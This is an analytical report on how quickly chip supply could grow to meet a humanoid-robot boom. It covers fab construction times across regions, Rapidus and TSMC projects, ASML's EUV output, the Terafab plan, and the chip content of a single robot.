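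Rapidus made quick early progress, starting a pilot line, a small production line for development, in April 2025. It printed its first 2 nm circuits that July, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025), but its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many of the chips worked. In December 2025 it released an early version of its process design kit, the rules and models that customers need to design chips for a particular production line.

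METI still considered Rapidus on schedule in April 2026. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) records that the company was by then in talks with more than 60 firms and had reached the stage of rough price estimates with about ten. METI approved a further ¥631.5 billion after outside experts had reviewed the technical work. But *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that the company had no committed volume customer in July. Rapidus planned to start at 6,000 wafers a month and grow to 25,000, slightly more than a typical leading-edge phase.

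Doubts about the schedule grew in November. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported that the company was keeping its target of production between October 2027 and March 2028. Ten days later, Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) said that Rapidus had made working transistors but was reportedly struggling to combine them into working cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. A processor needs many millions of these cells, so a line that cannot make them reliably is not ready for customers.

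On 3 December Rapidus postponed the start of production of its most advanced chips to the fiscal year ending in March 2029 or later, but kept the original date for others, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). That fiscal year begins in April 2028, although headlines such as البيان's *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026) give the year as 2029. The delay could therefore be as short as a few months, or much longer, since Rapidus has set no latest date.

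Rapidus blames the delay on customers' rising requirements for AI chips. It had planned to release two complete design kits in the current fiscal year, a standard one for uses such as cars and robots and a high-performance one for AI data centres. Only the high-performance kit is late. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei also reported difficulties with stable production and slow progress on memory cells, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). Both explanations could be right, since higher requirements are harder to meet when the process is immature, and the reports of memory trouble came nearly two weeks before the announcement.

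If the standard chips arrive on time, Rapidus will have taken 30 to 35 months to go from starting its pilot line to volume production, at least twice as long as TSMC took in Kumamoto to go from first machines to volume production. Its high-performance chips will come at least five and a half years after the company was founded, in line with TSMC's estimate of five to seven years to develop a node and build a fab for it. State money has paid for the building and the machines, but Rapidus still has to learn to run them. New leading-edge companies would therefore add little supply in the first several years of a robot boom, and most of the extra processors would have to come from TSMC and the few other firms that already make them.

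## Statistics on how long fabs take

Each of the projects in Arizona and Japan had its own reasons for being fast or slow. Averaging over many fabs reduces the effect of these individual circumstances, but published averages still range from about 20 months to more than three years, partly because they start or stop counting at different stages of a project.

### Averages for 635 fabs

In *No Permits, No Fabs*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, VerWey calculated the average number of days from the start of construction to production for fabs in each region. He used the fab database of SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials makers. The sample is about 635 fabs on new sites that started construction in 1990 or later and reached production by 1 December 2020.

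| Region | All fabs in the sample (days) | Fabs of at least 100,000 wafers a month (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 666 |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 731 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 655 |
| Americas | 736 | None built in the US |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 |
| World | 682 | – |

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives 736 days for the United States, but that figure covers all the Americas. The second column suggests that size adds little construction time, though outside China its data come from a handful of fabs per region.

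The differences between decades are larger than most of those between regions. American fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, a rise of 38%. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642, while China's fell from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. The United States built only 22 new fabs in the 2010s, down from 55 in the 1990s, so five projects that each ran three years late would account for nearly all of the American rise. Later fabs are also more complex, and the averages don't adjust for this.

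The sample leaves out projects that never reached production, such as cancelled fabs and buildings that stood empty. It also leaves out slow projects that were unfinished at the end of 2020. A fab begun in 2018 counts only if it took less than three years, so the averages for the last decade are probably too low. China's apparent improvement is the most doubtful because China was starting so many fabs.

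The production date is ambiguous too. In a chart from the same SEMI database, presented by the advisory firm ATREG (2022), a fab starts operating when it produces its first silicon, not when it reaches volume production. If VerWey's dates follow the same convention, his averages leave out the months between first silicon and when customers receive chips in quantity.

### Exyte's estimates and SEMI's rule

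Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte estimates that a fab takes 38 months to build in the United States and 34 in Europe, including permitting and design. His figure for Taiwan is weaker evidence because it comes from a single very large fab. Semiconductor Digest reports that this fab took about 20 months to build, while TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025) gives 19 months. Blaschitz said the fab's owner was American, though he did not name the owner, so the speed did not depend on having a Taiwanese chipmaker in charge.

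SEMI analyst Christian Dieseldorff gives a shorter rule of thumb in LaPedus's *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?*, where he says a fab might take 1.5 to 2 years from the start of construction to volume production.

| Estimate | Starts at | Stops at | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, world average | Start of construction | "Production", perhaps first silicon | 22 |
| VerWey, Taiwan in the 2010s | Start of construction | "Production", perhaps first silicon | 21 |
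| VerWey, United States in the 2010s | Start of construction | "Production", perhaps first silicon | 30 |
| Dieseldorff's rule | Start of construction | Volume production | 18 to 24 |
| Exyte, one fab in Taiwan | Probably start of construction | Not stated | 19 to 20 |
| Exyte, Europe | Permitting and design | Start of wafer production | 34 |
| Exyte, United States | Permitting and design | Start of wafer production | 38 |

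Design and permits take 6 to 12 months, according to the vendor estimate cited earlier. Subtracting that from Exyte's American figure leaves 26 to 32 months, which is consistent with VerWey's 30 months for the 2010s. The same subtraction for Europe leaves 22 to 28 months, consistent with VerWey's average of 23. Exyte's 20 months for a Taiwanese fab fits VerWey's average for Taiwan without any subtraction, which suggests that Exyte's figure covers only construction.

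Blaschitz's claim that a Western fab takes twice as long as a Taiwanese one probably counts different stages of work in the two places. American fabs in the 2010s still took about 1.4 times as long as Taiwanese ones, or nine months longer, when both are measured from the start of construction.

Dieseldorff's rule agrees with VerWey's world average, but both draw on SEMI's data, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The rule also seems too short for large new sites outside Taiwan, since the first fab in Kumamoto took 32 months and the first in Arizona took about 43. This may be partly because SEMI counts additions to existing sites. Its list of fabs due to start construction in 2025 included third phases at two TSMC sites in Taiwan. It also included Micron's New York fab, whose construction slipped to 2026.

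A robot fleet that doubled every year would grow about threefold in 20 months and ninefold in 38.

### Permits, shifts and experience

VerWey blames American permitting for part of the delay, but his averages can't be used to test this directly because they start when construction does, after most permits are in hand. He instead cites federal environmental impact statements, which a fab could need if it accepted a federal subsidy. Those filed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. He also cites Clean Air Act permits, which could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. Congress has since exempted certain fabs from the federal environmental reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

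Permits can also slow a fab after construction starts, because changing the equipment may require new approvals. Intel's flexible air permit for its fab in Aloha, Oregon, approved 150 to 200 such changes in advance. VerWey quotes an estimate that this saved "hundreds of business days", though many of those days may have overlapped with other work.

Taiwan does much of the preparation before a company asks for a site. When TSMC's construction team visited the mayor of Tainan in late 2025, the city had already planned and zoned industrial land, so it could promise to hand over a plot within three months. The city and TSMC signed the land contract in June 2026, and TSMC had started building a 2 nm fab there by October. The process took about ten months from visit to construction, only slightly faster than the 11 months between the announcement of the first Arizona fab and the start of work.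 Well-run permitting seems to save a few months on an ordinary project, and to save years only when the project would otherwise need a full federal review.

The nine-month gap during construction must come mostly from other causes. Shift patterns are an obvious candidate, but neither VerWey nor Exyte measures their effect. According to Exyte, a large fab needs 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. If each person works 200 hours a month, 35 million hours would take about 8,750 people 20 months, or 4,600 people 38 months. Working around the clock lets a builder use more workers on the same site, if it can hire enough of them.

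Blaschitz puts more weight on experience. He says Taiwanese contractors build fabs so often that their drawings can omit half of what Western ones contain, which would save time on design, questions and rework. His explanation is consistent with the slow installation of machines in Arizona, where many workers were new to the job. It also suggests that a country could catch up by building continuously, which the United States did not do in the 2010s.

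Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* blames complex regulation and inexperienced workers, a diagnosis in which the company has a commercial interest. It recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the plant before construction. Exyte's figures for construction times in America and Europe agree well with VerWey's data, so there is little sign that it inflated them. Its explanation is harder to check. Experience and staffing plausibly account for most of the nine months, and permits and owners' decisions to slow down for the rest.

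Blaschitz also says that construction costs about twice as much in the West as in Taiwan. Machines make up most of a fab's cost and are priced much the same everywhere, so the total cost is only about 10 to 30% higher in the West. A robot maker that badly needed chips would probably pay the extra.

### Mature-node fabs are not much faster

Two recent projects outside Japan provide little evidence that fabs for older chips are built quickly, even though older chips are simpler to make.

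Texas Instruments (2021) announced a site for up to four fabs in Sherman, Texas, and expected the first to begin production "as early as 2025". The company makes mature-node chips for power, motors and sensors, which robots need in large numbers. It broke ground in May 2022 (Texas Instruments, 2022), and the first fab entered production in December 2025, according to Texas Instruments' *Sherman, Texas*. The fab took 43 months from groundbreaking to production, the same as TSMC's first Arizona fab, even though its process is far simpler.

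Texas Instruments may not have been hurrying. Its article *The future starts with the first* explains that the company plans to raise output in line with customer demand, so it had little to gain by finishing early. But even the earliest date in the original plan, January 2025, would have meant more than 31 months of construction.

The fab in Dresden, Germany, is slower still. TSMC is building it with Germany's Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, through a joint venture called European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC). TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* (2024) gives a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers a month on 28/22 and 16/12 nm processes, the same range as Kumamoto's original plan. The groundbreaking ceremony was on 20 August 2024, and construction was due to start later that year. Fortune (2024) reported that production would begin by the end of 2027.

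ESMC's German fab held its topping-out ceremony on 14 September 2026, 25 months after its groundbreaking ceremony. The Kumamoto fab reached the same milestone in 11 months. Waiting for public money does not explain the difference, because the European Union approved €5 billion of German aid on the day of the groundbreaking, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024).

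ntv's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026) still gave 2027 as the start of production. But ESMC clarified that the production machines will enter the cleanrooms only in the second half of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *OFFIZIELLE KORREKTUR* (2026). TSMC needed 14 months from first machines to volume production in Kumamoto. At that pace Dresden would reach volume production between September 2028 and early 2029, at least four years after the groundbreaking. If ESMC does announce production in 2027, it will most likely mean test wafers or very small quantities.

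Fabs in Germany can also open on schedule. Infineon was due to open its own power-chip fab in Dresden on 2 July 2026, about three months ahead of plan, according to ntv's *Infineon-Werk bei Dresden startet früher als geplant* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Sachsens Minister drängt vor Chipfabrik-Eröffnung auf Tempo* (2026) reported that Saxony's economy minister was still calling for faster permits days before the opening.

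Owners had less reason to rush these mature-node fabs than leading-edge ones, as in Kumamoto. Still, a robot maker could not count on a new site to supply extra motor controllers much sooner than extra processors.

### The Tainan fabs

Averages are also a poor guide to how fast a determined builder could go. TSMC's current work in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, is a better one. The 3 nm fab it announced there in October 2026 is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. A robot fleet that doubled every year would grow by a factor of only about 2.4 to 3.2 in those 15 to 20 months.

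The schedule is probably less remarkable than it looks. In April 2026 TSMC had announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan for the first half of 2027, 9 to 14 months later. No company builds and equips a leading-edge fab in nine months, so construction must have been well under way before the announcement. The same may be true of the October project. TSMC must also have already reserved the machines, or be able to divert them from other sites, because newly ordered ones would arrive too late.

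The location also helps, because TSMC has already completed 20 fabs and packaging and testing plants in Tainan, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Building a fab in such a cluster is much like expanding an existing site, and VerWey's sample excludes expansions. Neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the new fab's capacity, and a small first phase would be easier to finish on time.

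TSMC can also speed up construction. Its Taichung fab for the A14 node, the generation after 2 nm, is about six months ahead of plan, according to *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축* (권, 2026). The first building should be complete in April 2027, with volume production in 2028. All these dates are targets, but they suggest that an experienced company on a prepared site can get from announcement to volume production in under two years. They don't support a time of under one year, except where much of the work came before the announcement.

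### How many fabs a country can build at once

Chip supply can also grow faster if companies build more fabs in parallel. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way worldwide, according to Zhang, including 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years.

China has the strongest long-term record of scaling up. VerWey counts 14 new-site fabs there in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s. Between 1990 and 2020, China also built 32 fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, more than the rest of the world combined, though foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own many of the advanced ones. SEMI put China's capacity at 8.85 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in 2024 and expected the country to keep investing aggressively. For most other large chipmaking regions, SEMI forecast capacity growth of no more than 5% in 2025.

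The number of fabs started each year varies. According to SEMI, companies started building 19 fabs worldwide in 2024, including eight in China, and planned to start 18 in 2025, including three in China.

Even at its fastest, China's fab construction grew much more slowly than a robot fleet that doubles every year. It rose about fivefold from the 1990s to the 2000s, or a doubling roughly every four years, and then by only a quarter in the following decade. Nothing like a robot boom was driving that growth, so it does not set an upper limit. But the growth was mostly at older nodes, where chipmaking machines are easier to buy than at the leading edge.

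## Counting the machines and wafers the industry can add

Every leading-edge chipmaker depends on ASML's EUV machines, so the number of those machines limits how many advanced chips the world can make in a year, however many factory buildings it has. Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, worked out this limit for 2030 in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. His figures are round because he gave them in conversation.

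### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel measures AI chips by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt of chips is enough processors and memory to draw a gigawatt when running in a data centre. Building and filling a data centre of that size costs about $50 billion. The United States is adding roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026.

A gigawatt of Rubin, the processor that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026, requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Patel estimates about 2 million passes for all the wafers. He does not break down the remaining 0.9 million, but they average about five per memory wafer.

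An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year (75 × 0.9 × 8,760). Two million passes a year therefore take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines, and Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. If output rises steadily between those figures, ASML will add about 430 machines in five years, for a total of 680 to 730. Patel uses 700, which at 3.5 machines per gigawatt could make enough chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres each year.

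The arithmetic is sound, but the result is an upper limit because it assumes that every EUV machine in the world is used for AI chips, which Patel says will not happen. For simplicity, he also leaves out improvements in the machines.

### The assumptions that matter most

The calculation uses only multiplication and division, so a 10% change in any input changes the result by about 10%. The most uncertain inputs therefore add the most uncertainty to the result.

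| Change to Patel's assumptions | Machines in 2030 | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 200 |
| Leave out machines shipped during 2030 | About 600 | About 170 |
| Half of all EUV capacity makes other chips | 700 | 100 |
| Each machine does 30% more work on average | 700 | 260 |
| Memory needs no EUV at all | 700 | About 330 |

The second row accounts for installation time. ASML takes each machine apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it at the customer's site takes many months, which means few machines shipped in 2030 would make chips that year.

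The share of EUV machines used for AI chips is probably the most uncertain input. Phones, PCs and ordinary memory also need EUV, as would the main processors in robots. A robot maker would therefore compete for part of the 200 gigawatts rather than getting extra capacity.

Patel's assumption of 75 wafers an hour is probably too low. According to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), ASML expected its customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of machines, because its latest model is more productive. Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they own. In its July 2026 results interview, ASML (2026) reported that its service and upgrade business brought in €2.8 billion in the quarter, €300 million more than expected, because customers wanted more output from their machines. According to Patel, ASML is also working to raise the light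 source's power from 500 to 1,000 watts. Brighter light shortens each exposure but not the time spent moving and aligning the wafer, so doubling the power would less than double the output.

The number of EUV passes per wafer could rise or fall. Memory makers hope to stack their cells in three dimensions by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce far more memory per pass. They would have to re-equip their fabs first, so stacking is unlikely to help much by 2030. For now, the number of passes is rising. ASML (2026) said in April that makers of both memory and advanced logic were using more EUV, which raises the number of machines needed for each wafer.

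A gigawatt also measures power, not computing. If later processors do more work per watt, as they have in the past, 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 will do much more computing than 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips would.

### ASML's plans since March

ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. Immersion machines use longer-wavelength deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water under the lens, and leading-edge fabs need them for many layers that do not require EUV. Patel's figure of 70 EUV machines for 2026 was slightly high. In July, ASML (2026) gave its capacity for that year as about 65. It planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028.

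| Machines | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 44 | 48 | About 65 | About 85 | About 110 |
| Immersion | 129 | 131 | About 130 | About 170 | About 220 |

The first two columns show shipments, and the others show capacity. From 2026 on, the EUV figures exclude the newest "high-NA" machines, which print finer patterns.

On these plans, ASML would pass 100 machines a year in 2028, about two years earlier than Patel expected. This has a limited effect on his ceiling, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will have shipped before then under either forecast. If ASML stays at 110 a year after 2028, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 machines by the end of 2030, enough for about 210 to 220 gigawatts. If its output keeps growing by 30% a year, they will have 840 to 890 machines, enough for about 240 to 255 gigawatts.

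By the same figures, ASML's plans would expand the stock of machines by about 25% a year, doubling it in roughly three years. To double it in one year, ASML would have to ship about 275 machines, more than four times its 2026 output. Better machines would add to this growth, but total chip output would still fall far behind a robot fleet that doubled every year. The fleet could keep doubling for a while, but only by taking a larger share of the chips.

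Hsiao's *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026) reports that ASML can carry out the two 30% increases without building new cleanrooms. It may need new ones to expand much further. The company started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

ASML's suppliers also have to expand. Patel divides an EUV machine into four main parts: the light source, made in San Diego; the stage that holds the pattern, made in Connecticut; and the wafer stage and optics, both made in Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the most important optics, about 18 mirrors per machine, each coated with extremely thin layers in which any defect can ruin the image. Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work and said the company had not tried to expand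 much. But Li (2026), in *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck*, reported that by July Zeiss was adding production capacity in Germany to relieve what Li called a critical constraint on ASML.

### How suppliers respond to high prices

Patel takes ASML's output as given in his count, but it depends partly on how much the company and its suppliers expect to sell. He argued that they were expanding slowly because they had lived through earlier booms and busts and did not believe the AI companies' forecasts. Each firm ordered a little less than its customer wanted, so the shortfall grew further down the supply chain.

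Later events support him on this point but undermine his numbers. ASML's EUV shipments rose by only four machines in 2025. With firmer orders, it planned a rise of about 17 in 2026 and larger rises after that. In *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, Sterling and Vifflin (2026) thought the July announcement might calm worries about a bottleneck. By October ASML expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to still fall short of demand and was looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase, according to Xinhua. Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

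Buyers of EUV machines could pay far more than they do. The 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the $50 billion data centre, and they keep working for years. Tripling their price would add at most about 5% to the cost of the data centre. According to Patel, ASML had until recently never raised prices by more than it had improved its machines. Hsiao reported that in July ASML was planning increases despite resistance from TSMC.

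No one knows how many more machines ASML would build if the price were much higher. It probably couldn't add many over a year or two, because the optics and stages need specialists who take a long time to train, but it could add a large number over five years. ASML has never had customers who would pay almost anything for machines and guarantee to buy them for a decade, as a booming robot industry might, so its past growth is a poor guide to how fast it could expand with such customers.

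Chipmakers could also get around a shortage of EUV machines by using older nodes, such as 7 nm, which can be made with immersion machines instead. Patel doubts this would work well for data centres. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and older nodes fit less computing on each chip, so more data has to move over the slow links between chips. A robot that runs its own model on one or two processors would lose less performance because it relies less on these links. It would still need more power and a larger battery for the same work, but an EUV shortage may constrain robots less than it constrains the data centres that train them.

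Patel thinks a simple replacement for EUV is very unlikely by 2030. Several companies hope to use particle accelerators as light sources, but accelerators are also large and complicated. He expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them.

### How the tightest input has changed

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main constraint only in 2028 or 2029. He says the bottleneck was CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method, a few years ago and electric power in 2025. For 2026 and 2027 he names cleanroom space, because memory makers stopped building fabs after losing money in 2023 and have nowhere to put new machines.

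*AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives quarterly estimates of the main inputs. The table shows yearly totals for every input except packaging, for which it shows monthly capacity at the end of the year.

| Input, worldwide | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 0.79 million | 1.42 million | 79% |
| 5 nm wafers | 1.70 million | 2.41 million | 41% |
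| CoWoS wafers a month, year-end | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 91% |

Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed price per wafer, then adding about a tenth for other companies. SemiAnalysis's figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4% to 12% lower in each quarter of 2025, which is fairly close given that TSMC does not publish these numbers. The HBM estimates are in dollars, so part of their growth may come from higher prices and newer, more expensive products.

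Packaging has grown fastest over the longer run. CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and analysts expected it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. That would be a sevenfold rise in three years, or a doubling about every 13 months, close to the pace of the faster robot scenarios. Packaging could grow this quickly because it started small and the process is much simpler than making wafers. Growth is already slowing, from 2.6-fold in 2024 to an expected 1.4-fold in 2026, and TSMC's customers were still short of packaging in July.

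AI companies got their extra wafers and memory partly by taking capacity from phones and PCs. Patel thinks this source is nearly used up, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. If he is right, further growth in AI chips has to come mostly from new capacity, which takes longer to add. Robots use a much smaller share of the world's wafers, so their makers could still grow quickly by outbidding other buyers.

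Epoch AI's data also suggest that fabs could remain the tighter limit for longer than Patel expects. Using all 700 EUV machines for AI would require 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, nearly eight times the world's output in 2025, and 34 million memory wafers. Producing the 3 nm wafers would take about 46 leading-edge phases of 20,000 wafers a month, close to 40 more than existed at the end of 2025. The memory wafers would fill about 19 large memory fabs. Since a fab takes three to five years to reach full output, companies would have to start most of these phases and fabs by 2027. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way, including some packaging plants. Unless chipmakers start many more fabs very soon, they may not have room in 2030 for all the EUV machines that ASML could sell them.

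### Terafab and the goal of a terawatt a year

The largest plan to escape these limits is Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. It is meant to make, package and test logic and memory chips on one campus in Texas. Its products would include processors for Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots and Cybercab driverless cars, and more powerful ones for SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit.

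Musk is building Terafab because existing chipmakers are expanding too slowly for him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, SpaceX and Tesla together expect to need more than one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of chips a year, far more than the whole world makes. They have not said when they expect to need that many. One terawatt is five times Patel's ceiling for all the world's AI chips in 2030.

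The investment research firm Bernstein made what it called a "very rough" estimate of the wafers and fabs needed to add a terawatt of computing power a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. It divided a terawatt by the power draw of an Nvidia server rack, then converted the number of racks into chips and wafers. This gave 22.4 million wafers a year for AI processors, 2.7 million for ordinary processors and 15.8 million for HBM. Bernstein estimated that this would require 142 to 358 fabs and cost $5 trillion.

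TSMC shipped 15 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers across all its nodes in 2025. Terafab would need 25.1 million wafers for logic alone, all of them leading-edge. That is more than six times the world's combined output at 3 and 5 nm in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Bernstein's published numbers do not fit together well. It assumed that a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, so 41 million wafers a year would fill only 68 fabs, less than half of its lower figure. At its assumed price of $35 billion per fab, $5 trillion would pay for about 142 fabs, not 358.

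Tom's Hardware redid the count with more realistic fab sizes.

| | Logic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 25.1 million | 15.8 million |
| Capacity of one fab, wafers a month | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Fabs needed at perfect yield | 105 | 9 |
| Fabs needed at lower yield | 126 (80% yield) | 12 (70% yield) |
| Cost at lower yield | $3.8 trillion | $240 billion |

Bernstein's fab sizes lowered the number of logic fabs, although the website suggests they inflated the total. At 50,000 wafers a month per fab, the same wafers would fill only 42 logic fabs. The adjustment for yield is also doubtful. Bernstein had already allowed for yield when it estimated the wafers, so adjusting again may count the same losses twice. If the adjustment is needed, an 80% yield calls for 131 logic fabs rather than 126. The total of roughly 115 to 140 fabs and $3–4 trillion is still more coherent than Bernstein's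 range.

The number of wafers needed per gigawatt is a larger uncertainty. Bernstein's figures come to about 25,000 logic wafers and 16,000 memory wafers. Patel's are 61,000 and 170,000, more than twice as many for logic and nearly eleven times as many for memory. The two used different generations of Nvidia hardware, and Patel seems to include ordinary memory as well as HBM, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap. On Patel's figures, a terawatt a year would need about 250 logic fabs and 95 memory fabs of the sizes that Tom's Hardware assumes.

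Both estimates also assume chips like Nvidia's, which draw a lot of power for their size. A robot's processor runs on a battery and usually draws less, so a terawatt of robot chips would take more wafers than a terawatt of data-centre chips.

Tom's Hardware's estimate that ASML would need 70 years at its 2025 pace to supply the 12,600 lithography machines for 126 logic fabs is too pessimistic. ASML is expanding, and the estimate compares different sets of machines. The 12,600 include all kinds of DUV machines, but the 179 that ASML reportedly shipped in 2025 are only EUV and immersion machines. Patel says ASML makes hundreds of DUV machines a year. Counting only EUV machines avoids this mismatch. With 20 EUV passes per logic wafer and five per memory wafer, a terawatt a year would need about 1,000 EUV machines on Bernstein's wafer counts and 3,500 on Patel's. At the 110 a year that ASML could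 make in 2028, that is 9 to 32 years of its entire output.

Even the most favourable estimate rules out a terawatt a year by the early 2030s, unless ASML expands far beyond its plans or someone finds a way to make advanced chips with much less EUV. The estimates are poor, but the conclusion holds because the goal far exceeds the supply of machines.

### Terafab's first phase

SpaceX and Tesla have committed to far less. In August 2026 they presented a $16.8 billion first phase in Grimes County, Texas, which is expected to use Intel's leading-edge 14A process. A 2 nm phase that starts 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion, so $16.8 billion would buy capacity for roughly 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month if all of it went on logic. Depending on whether Patel or Bernstein is right about wafers per gigawatt, that is enough logic for 2 to 6 gigawatts of chips a year, or less than 1% of the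 terawatt goal.

A phase of that size would need only about four or five EUV machines at Patel's 20 passes per wafer, and perhaps a few more at a newer node. ASML could supply these from its planned output if it put Terafab ahead of other customers. An analyst asked Musk in October whether SpaceX had ordered any. He did not answer directly, but he thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries (Cherney 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*).

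Current work is at a research fab in Austin. The companies plan to start up its machines in the first half of 2027 and to make a first SRAM test chip around May or June. They aim for volume production by the third quarter of 2028. Musk called these dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them, and he has missed many earlier targets. On Tesla's call the next day, he described the 2028 goal as making some kind of useful chip at scale, according to Eastmoney's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026). Such a chip could be simpler than a leading-edge AI processor.

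The schedule would take Terafab from its announced first phase to volume production in about two years. TSMC took 42 to 44 months from groundbreaking to volume production at its first Arizona fab, even though it had decades of experience and already ran the process in Taiwan. Patel thinks Musk could build a cleanroom in a year or two but could not develop a manufacturing process quickly. Tom's Hardware also did not expect Terafab to make chips with its own process before the 2030s.

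Both judgements came before the companies named Intel's process, which could save Terafab years of development. The time saved depends on how much Intel's engineers help run the line. The companies have not explained how they will work together, but Musk has said that Terafab will operate the fab itself.

Rapidus is the closest precedent for Terafab because it also began with another company's technology. It was reportedly still struggling with SRAM cells 16 months after printing its first circuits. Terafab plans to go from its first SRAM test chip to volume production in 13 to 16 months.

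## How many chips a robot fleet needs

A company that built a million humanoid robots a year, each with one main processor, would use about 10,000 leading-edge wafers a year. A typical fab phase starts that many in two weeks. Building a billion robots a year would take the full capacity of about 42 phases and more memory than the world now makes. These figures depend most on how much computing each robot needs, which software can change much faster than anyone can build a fab.

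### The chips in one robot

A humanoid robot contains 1,000 to 2,000 chips, about ten times as many as a conventional industrial robot, according to Xiao's *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?* (2026). A rough count of the motor electronics supports that range. Tesla's Optimus has 28 powered joints in its body and 50 more in its latest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. A typical joint motor needs six power transistors to switch its current. It also needs a controller, a driver chip for the transistors, a current sensor and a position sensor, all of which STMicroelectronics' *Humanoid Robot Reference Guide* lists. That makes about ten chips per motor, or about 780 for 78 motors. Small finger motors can use parts that combine several of these functions, which would lower the count, but cameras, motion sensors,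 battery management and networking add more chips.

Most humanoid makers buy their main computer ready-made, usually a module from Nvidia's Jetson series. Nvidia says the latest top model, Jetson Thor, has 128 GB of memory and draws up to 130 watts.

| Chips | Amount in one robot | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | One, about 400 mm² | N4 for Jetson Thor, 3 nm for Tesla's AI5 |
| Working memory (DRAM) | 128 GB with Jetson Thor, or 64 chips | Memory makers' own processes |
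| Motor controllers | About one per joint | Mostly mature |
| Motor drivers and power transistors | About seven per motor | Mature silicon or gallium nitride |
| Sensors | Hundreds, many of them in the joints | Mostly mature |
| Battery, power-supply and networking chips | Most of the rest | Mostly mature |

The information on processor nodes comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 10-Year Boom from Humanoids*. LaPedus's *5 Takeaways From TSMC's Ecosystem Conference* lists analog chips and image sensors among the products chipmakers still build on mature nodes.

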